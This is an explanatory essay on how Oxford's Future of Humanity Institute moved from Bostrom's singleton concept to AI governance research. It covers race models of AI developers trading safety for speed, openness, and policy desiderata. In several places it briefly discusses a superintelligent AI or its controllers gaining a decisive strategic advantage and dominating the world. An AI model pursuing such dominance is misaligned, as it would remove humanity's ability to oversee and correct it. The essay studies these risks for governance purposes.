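# How Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute moved from singleton theory to AI governance research

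## What a singleton is and which coordination problems it was meant to solve

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied the long-term prospects of human civilisation, especially the risks that could end it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 for an initial three years, with money from what is now the Oxford Martin School. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its members, FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years, and about forty staff just before the pandemic. Much of the early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. Artificial intelligence became a main subject after 2010, and from 2017 FHI built a team on AI governance, meaning the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them.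 That team became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 and left the university in 2021. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg lists the "singleton" among FHI's foundational concepts, though the idea is older than the institute. Bostrom was using the word by November 1998, when he was at the London School of Economics. That month he wrote in a mailing-list post, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* (Bostrom, 1998), that he was "still looking for a really good definition". He defined the term seven years later in a short note, which a philosophy journal published in 2006.

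### The definition and its many forms

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The alternative is a multipolar world, such as the present system of sovereign states, with several independent powers at the top and none able to control the others.

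Whether something counts as a singleton depends on who else is within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed or an alien civilisation lived close enough to interfere. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (an AI vastly better than humans at all important tasks) powerful enough that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for singletons with no government at all. Suppose a moral code requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted it and can check who complies, outsiders do better by joining, so the code spreads until everyone follows it. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is prescriptive enough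 to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values.

A singleton can also be internally diverse. According to the 1998 post, the concept does not imply "unity of mind", since a singleton could contain many independent minds, and the hypothesis that one will form does not specify its goals. The 2005 note compares this internal variety to that of a liberal democratic state, and describes a hypothetical machine that would enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, while the inhabitants hardly noticed it.

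For Bostrom, these cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems. The definition is therefore more functional than it first appears. In a world with one universal moral code, nobody at the top makes decisions in the ordinary sense, so the word "agency" applies only very loosely. Because the term "singleton" covers both the republic and the dictatorship, someone who favours "a singleton" in general is committed to very little.

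### Four problems for a world of many powers

A coordination problem is, roughly, a situation in which parties who each act sensibly for themselves produce a result they would all rather have avoided. Bostrom gives four examples that he thinks may be unsolvable in a world with many independent agencies at the top.

The first problem Bostrom lists is arms races. Each power arms because the others might, and the weapons he has in mind, including future ones based on nanotechnology, could cause enormous destruction or even extinction. He adds that arms races are costly even without a war. A singleton would have no reason to enter an arms race because it would have no rivals.

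Bostrom's next case is a race to colonise space, which he takes from a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson. In *Existential Risks* (2002), an earlier paper on threats to humanity's future, Bostrom explained that selection in such a race favours colonisers that use all their resources to send out more probes. Those that stop to use resources for something worthwhile fall behind, and the race eventually uses up what Hanson called the cosmic commons. Bostrom had already used this scenario in 1998 to illustrate what a singleton is not, because the outcome is wasteful for everyone taken together and a world with a singleton would not produce it.

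Extreme inequality is the problem closest to later worries about AI. In this scenario, a state, an elite group or a single person gains a decisive technological advantage, for instance through superintelligence, and uses it to harm everyone else or to take an enormous share of the world's resources. The winner might well become a singleton in the process. Bostrom's solution is a singleton that exists before the breakthrough and could distribute the benefits more equally. Extreme inequality fits awkwardly on a list of coordination problems, because the harm comes from one party's victory. The coordination failure happens earlier, when each contender could still gain from being bound by a common authority but no authority can bind them all.

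The last problem is evolution. Bostrom sees no firm reason to suppose that evolutionary pressures will always push in desirable directions, and competition among future beings could favour traits that make their world terrible. A singleton could deliberately change which traits help beings survive and reproduce, which Bostrom calls reshaping the population's fitness function. Once a harmful evolutionary process or a colonisation race has begun, it may be impossible to stop, and *Existential Risks* suggests that the only feasible defence may be to keep it from starting.

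Bostrom claims only that solving these problems may require a singleton. He can support this with Hanson's model for the colonisation race. For arms races, the most familiar of the four problems, he does not ask how well several powers could control them through treaties, deterrence or mutual inspection, although states have long experience of all three. The note therefore makes it plausible that some problems are very hard for a multipolar world to solve, but does not establish that only a singleton could solve them.

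### What a bad singleton would cost

Bostrom says that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral", and he devotes a section to the bad ones. His main worry is concentration, since a singleton's failure, unlike an individual state's, would be a failure of the whole civilisation.

A world of many states also has ways of limiting the damage. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors overtake it, and they may invade or intervene. Some of its people leave, technology developed elsewhere spreads into it, and reformers can point to more successful societies. All of these mechanisms depend on outside societies, which a singleton doesn't have. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce the danger by preserving a variety of societies within itself. That helps only up to a point, because a regime that had already turned bad would have little reason to keep the variety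 that might undermine it.

The damage might also be permanent, because a singleton with good enough surveillance, mind control and other security technology could suppress every internal challenge. Bostrom had described this before FHI existed. In *Existential Risks*, he imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world, makes its government proof against insurrection, and permanently halts humanity's development. He also imagines a small group that controls the first superintelligence, selects its goals, and so imposes its own peculiar values on everything that follows. He thought permanent stagnation much less likely than sudden extinction, but he gave "substantial probability" to the family of scenarios that includes the small group with a superintelligence.

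Bostrom also describes two lesser drawbacks. Some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, and whether the gains from coordination would outweigh the waste depends on how the singleton is built and how severe the coordination problems are. Trying to create a singleton could also be dangerous, especially if a nation used force while its opponents still had significant power. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent one could, in some situations, have drawbacks and risks too.

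### The singleton hypothesis and the routes to one

Bostrom treats whether a singleton will form as a separate question from whether one would be desirable. The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form one. He calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis is "more likely true than not".

His historical argument is that human beings have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to multinational organisations and regional alliances, and that this trend, if it continues, ends in a single unit. This is weak support, because the same history is compatible with a world that settles permanently into three or four large blocs, and because the last step differs from the earlier ones in removing all outside competition. The hypothesis is easier to believe because it is so broad. It sets no date, and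 any of the forms above would make it true, from a world dictatorship to a shared moral code.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton might form if an agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology. The agency could then use its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies most important to its security. Other technologies would have a less direct effect. Better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, would make central control easier, while wider use of cryptography would make it harder.

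A singleton could also arise by agreement. If coordination problems become more pressing and more visible, support for one could build gradually, and a catastrophe such as a war with weapons of mass destruction could speed this up. Bostrom cites two precedents that grew out of world wars, the League of Nations and the United Nations, and calls them the most ambitious efforts so far at limited world government. Neither came close to having the powers in his definition. He also accepts that people might decide a singleton's drawbacks and risks outweigh its benefits, and successfully resist it.

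### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the "decisive lead" a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological or other lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world if it chose to. The holder might not choose to, so gaining the advantage does not necessarily create a singleton. How large a lead is needed also depends on the period and the holder's rivals. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today.

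Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter guide for an online reading group, sets out the book's reasoning about how one AI project could get so far ahead of the others. Leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A lead of that size means little if AI improves slowly, but if AI improves very fast and keeps accelerating, a project that started only slightly later may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Grace adds her own caution that an AI could surpass the rest of humanity in total capability without giving anybody a decisive advantage, because different parties might control different copies of it.

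Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to the same guide, doubted that the gap would open. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better method still tends to progress more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, he noted, the team would produce only a modest fraction of world output. Hanson made the related objection that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no one place where a single project could improve it all at once. Miles Brundage quotes this objection with some sympathy in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* (2015), his review of the book. If Christiano and Hanson are right, the world will stay multipolar for longer, and the coordination problems will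 last longer too.

### Five parts that come apart

Singleton thinking, then, is a bundle of claims, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject the rest.

The argument for a singleton starts from the claim that a world of many independent powers cannot solve some problems. Many people who oppose world government could accept that claim and look for solutions in treaties, professional norms or better incentives.

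The proposed solution is a single agency at the top, with much broader power than the coordination problems require. A singleton is supreme over everyone and controls the major features of its whole domain. An international body with authority over one dangerous technology, but none over taxes or territory, would not meet Bostrom's definition even if it did its job perfectly.

A singleton could form through a decisive lead, surveillance or gradual agreement. A decisive lead can put one party in charge without anyone else's consent, while gradual agreement requires the consent of many. Surveillance can support either route, by helping a conqueror detect resistance or helping the parties to a treaty check compliance.

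The danger of a singleton is permanent misrule. People don't have to favor a singleton to worry about this, and those who think one is likely but undesirable have even more reason to. The surveillance that could make a singleton possible could also make a bad one impossible to remove.

Finally, Bostrom's concept is neutral about the form of government. It specifies how much power the top agency has, but not who holds that power, how they got it or what they owe to everyone else. Anyone advising governments or companies would have to answer at least some of those questions. Brundage found a similar gap in the 2014 book. He thought its chapters on society were lucid but "fairly abstract", and that Bostrom saw that collaboration between AI projects was critical but did not suggest how to bring it about among competing companies.

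## The race model and the openness paper, 2013 to 2017

The dispute over whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage rested mostly on judgement and historical analogy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) asks a narrower question that algebra could settle, which is how much safety the winner will have given up if several teams each want to build the first advanced AI. FHI issued the eight-page paper as a technical report in October 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The paper assumes that the first AI will be very powerful. It adds a way to express a lead, and the stakes of losing, as numbers.

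### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so any increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone. The losers' precautions make no difference, because their AIs never run.

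A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Enmity, *e*, is the same for all teams and ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A decisive advantage enters the model through *e*, since a team that expects the winner to dominate it has good reason to mind losing.

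Enmity, *e*, depends on how bad the disaster would be as well as on how hostile the teams are. Suppose a team values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −9. The model's scale runs from 0 for disaster to 1 for victory, so losing is worth 0.9 and enmity is only 0.1. Even bitter rivals therefore have low enmity in the model if they fear extinction much more than defeat.

The last symbol is *µ*, the highest capability a team can have. The model draws each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and *µ*. Cutting corners can decide the race when *µ* is low, but when *µ* is high, differences in capability are large compared with anything a team can gain that way.

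Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They picture the teams reaching it gradually, each repeatedly cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

### What the teams know about one another

The equilibrium depends on the information the teams have, and the paper solves three cases.

With no information, teams don't even know their own capability, so they all choose the same safety level, *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each victory it takes from a rival is worth *se*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and those wins would now come with a slightly more dangerous AI, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that value exceeds 1, every team chooses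 total safety.

With private information, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. It chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Strong teams take more precautions because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take fewer to improve their chances.

With public information, every team knows every other team's capability, and the only gap that matters is Δ, the top team's lead over the second. The top team always wins, and its safety level is Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller.

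In a race between teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the lead is 0.2. At enmity 1 the leader's safety is 0.2, and there is an 80% chance of disaster. At enmity 0.4 the leader's safety rises to 0.5, but no higher, because the second team would then do better by overtaking. When the leader's safety is 0.5, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which gives it an expected payoff of about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.6 with probability 0.5, an expected payoff of 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the second team could win with safety just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.36 if it let the leader win. At this enmity, the leader could choose total safety only with a lead of 0.4 or more.

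Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster. The paper's formulas yield these figures:

| Setting | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

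Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, but adding teams usually does, partly because the top two are then more likely to be close in capability. Adding teams can reduce the risk when information is private and capability matters a great deal. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

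Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that complete ignorance is always the safest case, or ties for safest. Whether private or public information is more dangerous varies, as the last row of the table shows, but when capability matters a lot, public information is worse. In that case a disaster requires only that the second team happens to be close behind the first, whereas under private information it requires every team to be weak, which is much rarer. The paper calls this an information hazard, a harm that comes from true information.

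"Racing to the Precipice" suggests building trust between groups and nations, sharing discoveries, merging teams into joint projects, and favouring technical approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. A single team without rivals would choose total safety because it would gain nothing by rushing. This applies Bostrom's point about arms races and singletons on a small scale, with a more modest remedy. Merging five AI projects into two reduces the danger in the model without creating anything like a supreme world authority.

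### The assumptions behind the numbers

In the model, teams in a very close race take almost no safety precautions because the highest score wins with certainty. When two teams are nearly level, a tiny cut in safety is enough to turn defeat into victory. If luck played a part, the same cut would only slightly improve a team's chance of winning.

It matters just as much that each team chooses only once, so no team can watch a rival, respond to what it does or promise restraint on condition that others show it too. The authors mention that teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium, but the equations do not include such an agreement. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. A real developer might cut corners because it underestimated the danger, a case the model does not cover.

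The oddest of the three cases is the one in which a team doesn't know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues defend it by pointing out that AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would succeed. That defence weakens as a technology matures and developers can see what their own systems do.

### Openness and the leader's margin

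Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), first released as an FHI technical report in 2016, applies this way of thinking to a choice AI companies were actually making. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were publishing much of their research and releasing some of their code, and the new company OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. Bostrom asks whether more openness would be good for the world.

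Bostrom treats openness as several things that come in degrees. A developer can be open about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals without being open about the rest. When he uses the word without qualification, he means releasing code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

Bostrom thinks the short-term case for openness is fairly simple, because once code exists, more people can use it at almost no extra cost. Over a somewhat longer period, the effect on progress is unclear. A firm that cannot keep its discoveries to itself may invest less in making them, but openness also spares researchers from duplicating one another's work and helps firms recruit talented people who want to build a reputation. Bostrom guesses that a single developer's decision to be more open would probably speed AI up a little. He thinks faster progress would probably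 do more good than harm in the near and medium term, despite military uses, surveillance and lost jobs.

The long term differs because it brings in two further problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people AI empowers to use it for the common good. Faster AI development leaves less time to solve the control problem, but Bostrom considers this effect weak because a little more openness would change the pace only modestly. He gives more weight to the effect of openness on competition. If all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be near the front in the final stage. He cites the race model here.

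A narrow lead can keep a developer from pausing for safety work or accepting a safer AI that performs worse. Bostrom imagines a control method that needs six months of work after the rest of the AI is finished. A leader with a comfortable margin can spend those six months, but one with close rivals may lose first place to someone less careful. Similarly, if a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead could use it. The more competitors are near the front, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without safeguards.

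Bostrom suggests that a leader with enough slack could use the time to bring about global coordination, "for instance, by forming a 'singleton'", and so permanently stop others from launching more efficient but worse forms of AI. He counts a lower chance of a singleton among the costs of openness, because some future technology might strongly favour attack over defence and because competition could multiply digital workers until they barely earn enough to cover their upkeep. Openness also lowers the chance that a small group captures the future. Bostrom finds this attractive and counts it separately, since a singleton need not be a dictatorship.

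OpenAI's founders had argued the opposite, that spreading AI widely would protect people from any one holder. Bostrom accepts that openness makes monopoly less likely, but he doubts that many AIs would keep one another in check. AIs built from the same open code could share the same flaw, and a balance of power among them might not last or benefit people.

Bostrom also sees long-term benefits in openness. Outsiders can find dangers that a project's own staff overlook, and developers probably fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, where failures are obvious. Lasting commitments to share the results of AI would also give rivals less reason to hurry. In the race model's terms, such commitments lower enmity (*e*), while shared code narrows the lead (Δ). The leader's safety under public information is Δ/*e*, so halving both would leave safety unchanged. Bostrom doesn't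 put it in these terms, and he has no measurements to show which effect is larger.

His advice therefore varies with the kind of openness. He favours sharing safety techniques, goals and plans for governance. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. For code and science, he considers starting open and closing as the final stage approaches, but notes that a company that can close whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share anything. He describes the analysis as preliminary. His central worry also depends on the leader using its lead to improve safety, and on its rivals being less careful.

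### Are closer races more dangerous?

Later models mostly confirm that rivalry reduces safety. According to the literature review in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. That fits the 2013 result on the number of teams. Later models give less support to the claim about narrow leads.

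*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a confirmation. It models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Both race when they are almost level and neither fears catastrophe enough to pause. A smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain, as does doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But a wide gap isn't always safe. In one region of the model, called Subversion, the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the trailing state takes the opportunity to race.

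Stafford, Trager and Dafoe go further in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, published by GovAI, and find conditions in which a close race is safer. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge by chance, and in each period they can deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the state behind has little hope, that state holds back unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous, as in the 2013 model. If enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it deploys the technology despite the risk while it is behind, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the danger, because states may respond by using versions they would otherwise have avoided.

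There is some behavioural evidence that laggards are more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. We can't infer from a laboratory game how governments or AI companies would behave, but the result counts against assuming that a large lead makes a race safe.

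*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) gives the lead a different purpose. It models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a constant rate, *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at rate *β*. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous an all-out race would be. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), lasting restraint cannot hold. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, both firms racing at every stage is not an equilibrium. Between these two values, racing and restraint are both stable.

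In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. If the follower intends to race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down until the follower catches up, and 0.3448 by racing at once. The leader therefore races, though both firms would be better off holding back together. If each firm expects the other to slow down once they are level, the leader makes joint restraint possible by letting the follower catch up, and from then on both advance no faster than safety does. The firms can do this without an authority above them, but only when the hazard is high enough and safety hasn't fallen too far behind.

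### Is better information more dangerous?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, tested the information hazard by relaxing the assumption that the best performer always wins. Their model keeps capability, safety and enmity, and adds a number *m* for decisiveness, which measures how reliably the better performer wins. By their formula, a team whose capability minus safety is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, and 77% when *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the model reproduces the 2013 result, with the leader's safety equal to lead divided by enmity.

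Public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, the order changes at about *m* = 6. Below that, openness about capabilities makes the race safer. A team that knows its rival's position can learn that the race is close, which encourages recklessness, or that it is lopsided, which calms both sides. The calming effect is stronger when small advantages don't decide the race. The old finding still holds for teams that don't know even their own capability, which run no more risk than teams with private information.

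Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cold-war history. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme in the late 1950s. The United States believed it was far behind, couldn't check, and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Sputnik's launch, by contrast, openly revealed a close race and sped up the American satellite programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals to do the same. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they can't confirm the model, because the authors picked them to fit its categories and nobody can measure decisiveness directly.

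These results concern what rivals know before they make a single choice. Information looks better when rivals can keep responding to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, each of two firms advances until it decides to stop for good. When the danger is high, each wants to stop if the other does. If stopping is visible at once, the first firm to stop can count on its rival to follow. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Transparency still has a drawback, because a firm that can quickly confirm its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second. When the firms only partly trust each other, somewhat faster detection can therefore prevent an early stop that slower detection would have allowed, though very fast detection makes it possible again.

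*Cooperating against Catastrophe* supports disclosure more firmly than the 2013 paper, which had suggested that teams might do better in some conditions to keep their knowledge secret, and had added in a footnote that secrecy could hinder agreements. The later paper makes the footnote's point its main result for firms that can observe each other and adjust. In one version of its model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival can react, so at intermediate levels of danger firms continue to show restraint only if the delay is short.

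## The policy desiderata paper, 2016 to 2020

The race model dealt with how careful an AI developer should be, and the openness paper with how much it should publish. In the summer of 2016 Bostrom was also working on a broader paper, which the Future of Humanity Institute described in an update as being on "cooperation, legitimacy, and governance in AI development". His co-authors were Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Carrick Flynn, who managed research projects at FHI.

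The three asked what people should look for in any plan for governing the arrival of superintelligence. They listed twelve desiderata, or properties that a good policy or institution should have and that its designers must weigh against one another. The singleton appears in the list once, as a possible means to one of the twelve.

### From working paper to book chapter

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn released the first version, a working paper called *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, in December 2016, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's annual review for that year. They revised it heavily in 2018. They first called the new version *Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* and then *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach*. It became a chapter under that last title in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 Oxford University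 Press collection edited by S. Matthew Liao.

The tone changed along with the title. The 2016 abstract opened with the statement that superintelligence "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century". In the 2018 abstract, superintelligence is a "speculative prospect" and the policy context is "hypothetical", which is easier for a sceptical reader to accept.

A reader's summary posted online, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, compares the paper's 2016 and 2018 versions. The 2016 version only hinted at the vector field method, which gives the later version its subtitle. The last of the paper's four headings was "Mode" in 2016 and contained one desideratum, "Responsibility and wisdom". The 2018 version renamed the heading "Process" and listed three desiderata under it. The new list includes speed and decisiveness but no longer uses the word "responsibility".

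### What the paper assumes

Bostrom and colleagues imagine cheap, generally intelligent machines that can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early versions might quickly build better ones, and economic growth might speed up by several orders of magnitude. The researchers suppose this could happen within the century.

The paper treats these claims as assumptions and doesn't argue for any of them. It suggests that a reader who thinks they are false can treat the analysis as an intellectual exercise. But a footnote mentions surveys in which most machine-learning researchers thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2050 or 2060.

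The paper's reasoning therefore depends little on when the transition happens and more on how it happens. If AI spread slowly through many firms and countries, existing institutions would have more time to adapt, and the case for several of the twelve desiderata would be much weaker.

The paper uses "governance" broadly, to include norms and arrangements from companies, investors and charities as well as the actions of states. A desideratum can qualify because it would serve the self-interest of influential parties, even if no moral theory requires it.

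### The vector field method

People disagree about what policy is for. Bostrom and colleagues ask in which direction special circumstances should move each view, without first deciding which view is right. They neither defend one moral standard nor assume several in turn and work out what each implies.

The name comes from mathematics, where a vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space, like the wind arrows on a weather map. Here each point is a moral or political position, and the arrow shows which way the circumstances push it. In the paper's notation, someone who gives a goal weight *X* under present conditions should give it weight *f*(*X*) in special circumstances *Y*, where *f* is a fairly simple function that applies across many positions.

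The paper's example is economic equality. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that a libertarian gives equality a weight of 2 out of 10 and a socialist gives it 8. If *f* adds 1 in the circumstances *Y*, their weights become 3 and 9. They are still as far apart as before, but both now think policy should give equality more weight. The function can also be more complicated. Circumstances might make some kinds of inequality irrelevant and others more important, so everyone has to rethink what equality means.

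The method works only if the implications of superintelligence follow some pattern across ideologies. If they were different for every ideology, according to the paper, *f* would be "nothing more than a lookup table", and analysts would have to go back to arguing about values or taking them one at a time. The person who wrote the online notes took this to mean that facts matter separately from values. A commenter replied that the method needs something stronger, which is that facts matter in a shared way to people with different values. Someone who cares about material consumption and someone who cares about dignity and relationships may draw only loosely related conclusions from the same fact.

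Bostrom and colleagues add a universalizability condition in a footnote. Suppose the special circumstances give *A* more reason than usual to harm *B*, and *B* more reason than usual to harm *A*. The general advice would then be that everyone should put more emphasis on attacking each other. Nobody would want that as a general policy, so it cannot be a desideratum. The condition would also rule out advice to race. Each of several rivals may have good reason to build AI faster, but if hurrying raises the risk of a shared disaster, telling everyone to hurry is bad advice for all of them.

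The arrows in the paper show the direction of a change but not its size, which limits their use. If a government gives speed a weight of 4 and safety a weight of 2, and superintelligence doubles both weights, the government will trade one against the other exactly as it did before, so knowing that both matter more doesn't help it decide what to do when they conflict.

### The twelve desiderata

| Heading | Special circumstance | Desideratum | What it asks for |
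|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Technology could advance very far, very fast | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence in the end, and useful products soon |
| Efficiency | AI could destroy humanity | AI safety | Affordable ways to make AI behave as intended, and developers who use them |
| Efficiency | Global coordination could fail catastrophically | Conditional stabilization | Drastic measures in time, if only they would avert catastrophe |
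| Efficiency | Change could outrun institutions | Non-turbulence | Political systems that adapt and keep order |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk | Universal benefit | A share of the gains for everyone exposed |
| Allocation | Wealth could become enormous | Epsilon-magnanimity | Support for many values that cost only a tiny share of resources |
| Allocation | Wealth and power could shift sharply, and nobody knows to whom | Continuity | Order, chances to insure, and no needless concentration or reshuffling |
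| Population | Digital minds could have interests | Mind crime prevention | Little or no mistreatment of sentient digital minds |
| Population | Digital populations could grow extremely fast | Population policy | Coordinated, far-sighted choices about creating new beings |
| Process | The problems would be new, deep and technical | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers with unusual amounts of all three |
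| Process | Events could move faster than treaties | Speed and decisiveness | Rapid decisions with global effect, or a way to slow events down |
| Process | AI could undermine existing norms | Adaptability | Rules and principles that people can revise to fit |

### Efficiency

The efficiency desiderata concern how much total benefit there is. Expeditious progress has two parts, because people differ in how long they are willing to wait. Someone who cares about humanity's whole future mainly wants civilisation to reach its potential eventually, while people who care about their own survival may want superintelligence to come soon enough to extend their lives. As an odd exception, the paper notes that people who care little about distant years of their own lives might prefer to put off a risky transition until they are close to death.

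On AI safety, the test of a policy is how much effort it would devote to the problem, adjusted for the quality of that effort. The expense, delay and loss of performance from safety techniques must also be small enough that developers will use them, a point Bostrom had made at length in the openness paper.

The paper then lists ways coordination might fail. Superintelligence could help someone discover a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build. Developers could race each other. Countries that protected digital workers from exploitation could lose business to countries that did not. Evolution could push society into a terrible state unless the whole world acted together to prevent it.

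Much of this repeats the four problems in the 2005 singleton note. The paper still includes evolution, largely replaces the arms race with a race to build AI, and puts extreme inequality under allocation. It now treats space colonisation, through settlement by self-replicating spacecraft, as an opportunity, and does not repeat the earlier worry about a wasteful colonisation race.

Non-turbulence is the most ordinary of the four desiderata. Governments may rush into bad rules or pass good ones too late, and international institutions are weaker and slower to respond than national ones.

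### Allocation

The argument for universal benefit starts with a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds superintelligence, she bears part of the risk without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she also receive a share of the gains. Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, which says that policymakers should consider having people compensated for the risks that others impose on them, even if no harm follows. Such compensation matters most when payment after the event is impossible, for instance because the victim is dead or the culprit cannot pay, and human extinction would be the extreme case. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that if innovators had to pay for the risks they impose but got no credit for the wider benefits they create, their incentives could be worse than if policy ignored both.

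Continuity deals with two kinds of upheaval. Concentration means that wealth or influence becomes more unequal, and at the limit one person owns everything. Permutation means that future rank has less to do with present rank. The paper gives four reasons to expect more of one or the other:

- AI could shift income from wages to capital, which fewer people own.
- The first developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage and determine the whole future.
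- Rapid technological change could make some people rich by luck and ruin others.
- Automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without public support.

The authors say that extreme versions of both upheavals are more likely in a machine intelligence revolution than in ordinary times, though they say they cannot fully justify this claim. They do not predict either upheaval.

The argument for continuity also draws on uncertainty about who will win. The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. The paper argues that people are now actually in a similar position, because nobody knows who will build superintelligence, or where. Most people gain less from each extra dollar as they become richer, so they would benefit from agreeing in advance to share the winnings.

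The same reasoning applies to power. According to the paper, most people would rather have certain control over one life, their own, than a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. The expected number of lives is one in both cases, so the preference shows how little people value power beyond the first unit. The authors conclude that a fairly wide distribution of power is desirable, at least enough for individuals to keep a decent degree of control over their own lives. However, wide distribution is not a separate desideratum, and the list addresses it only under continuity, which requires that concentration not be "unnecessarily large".

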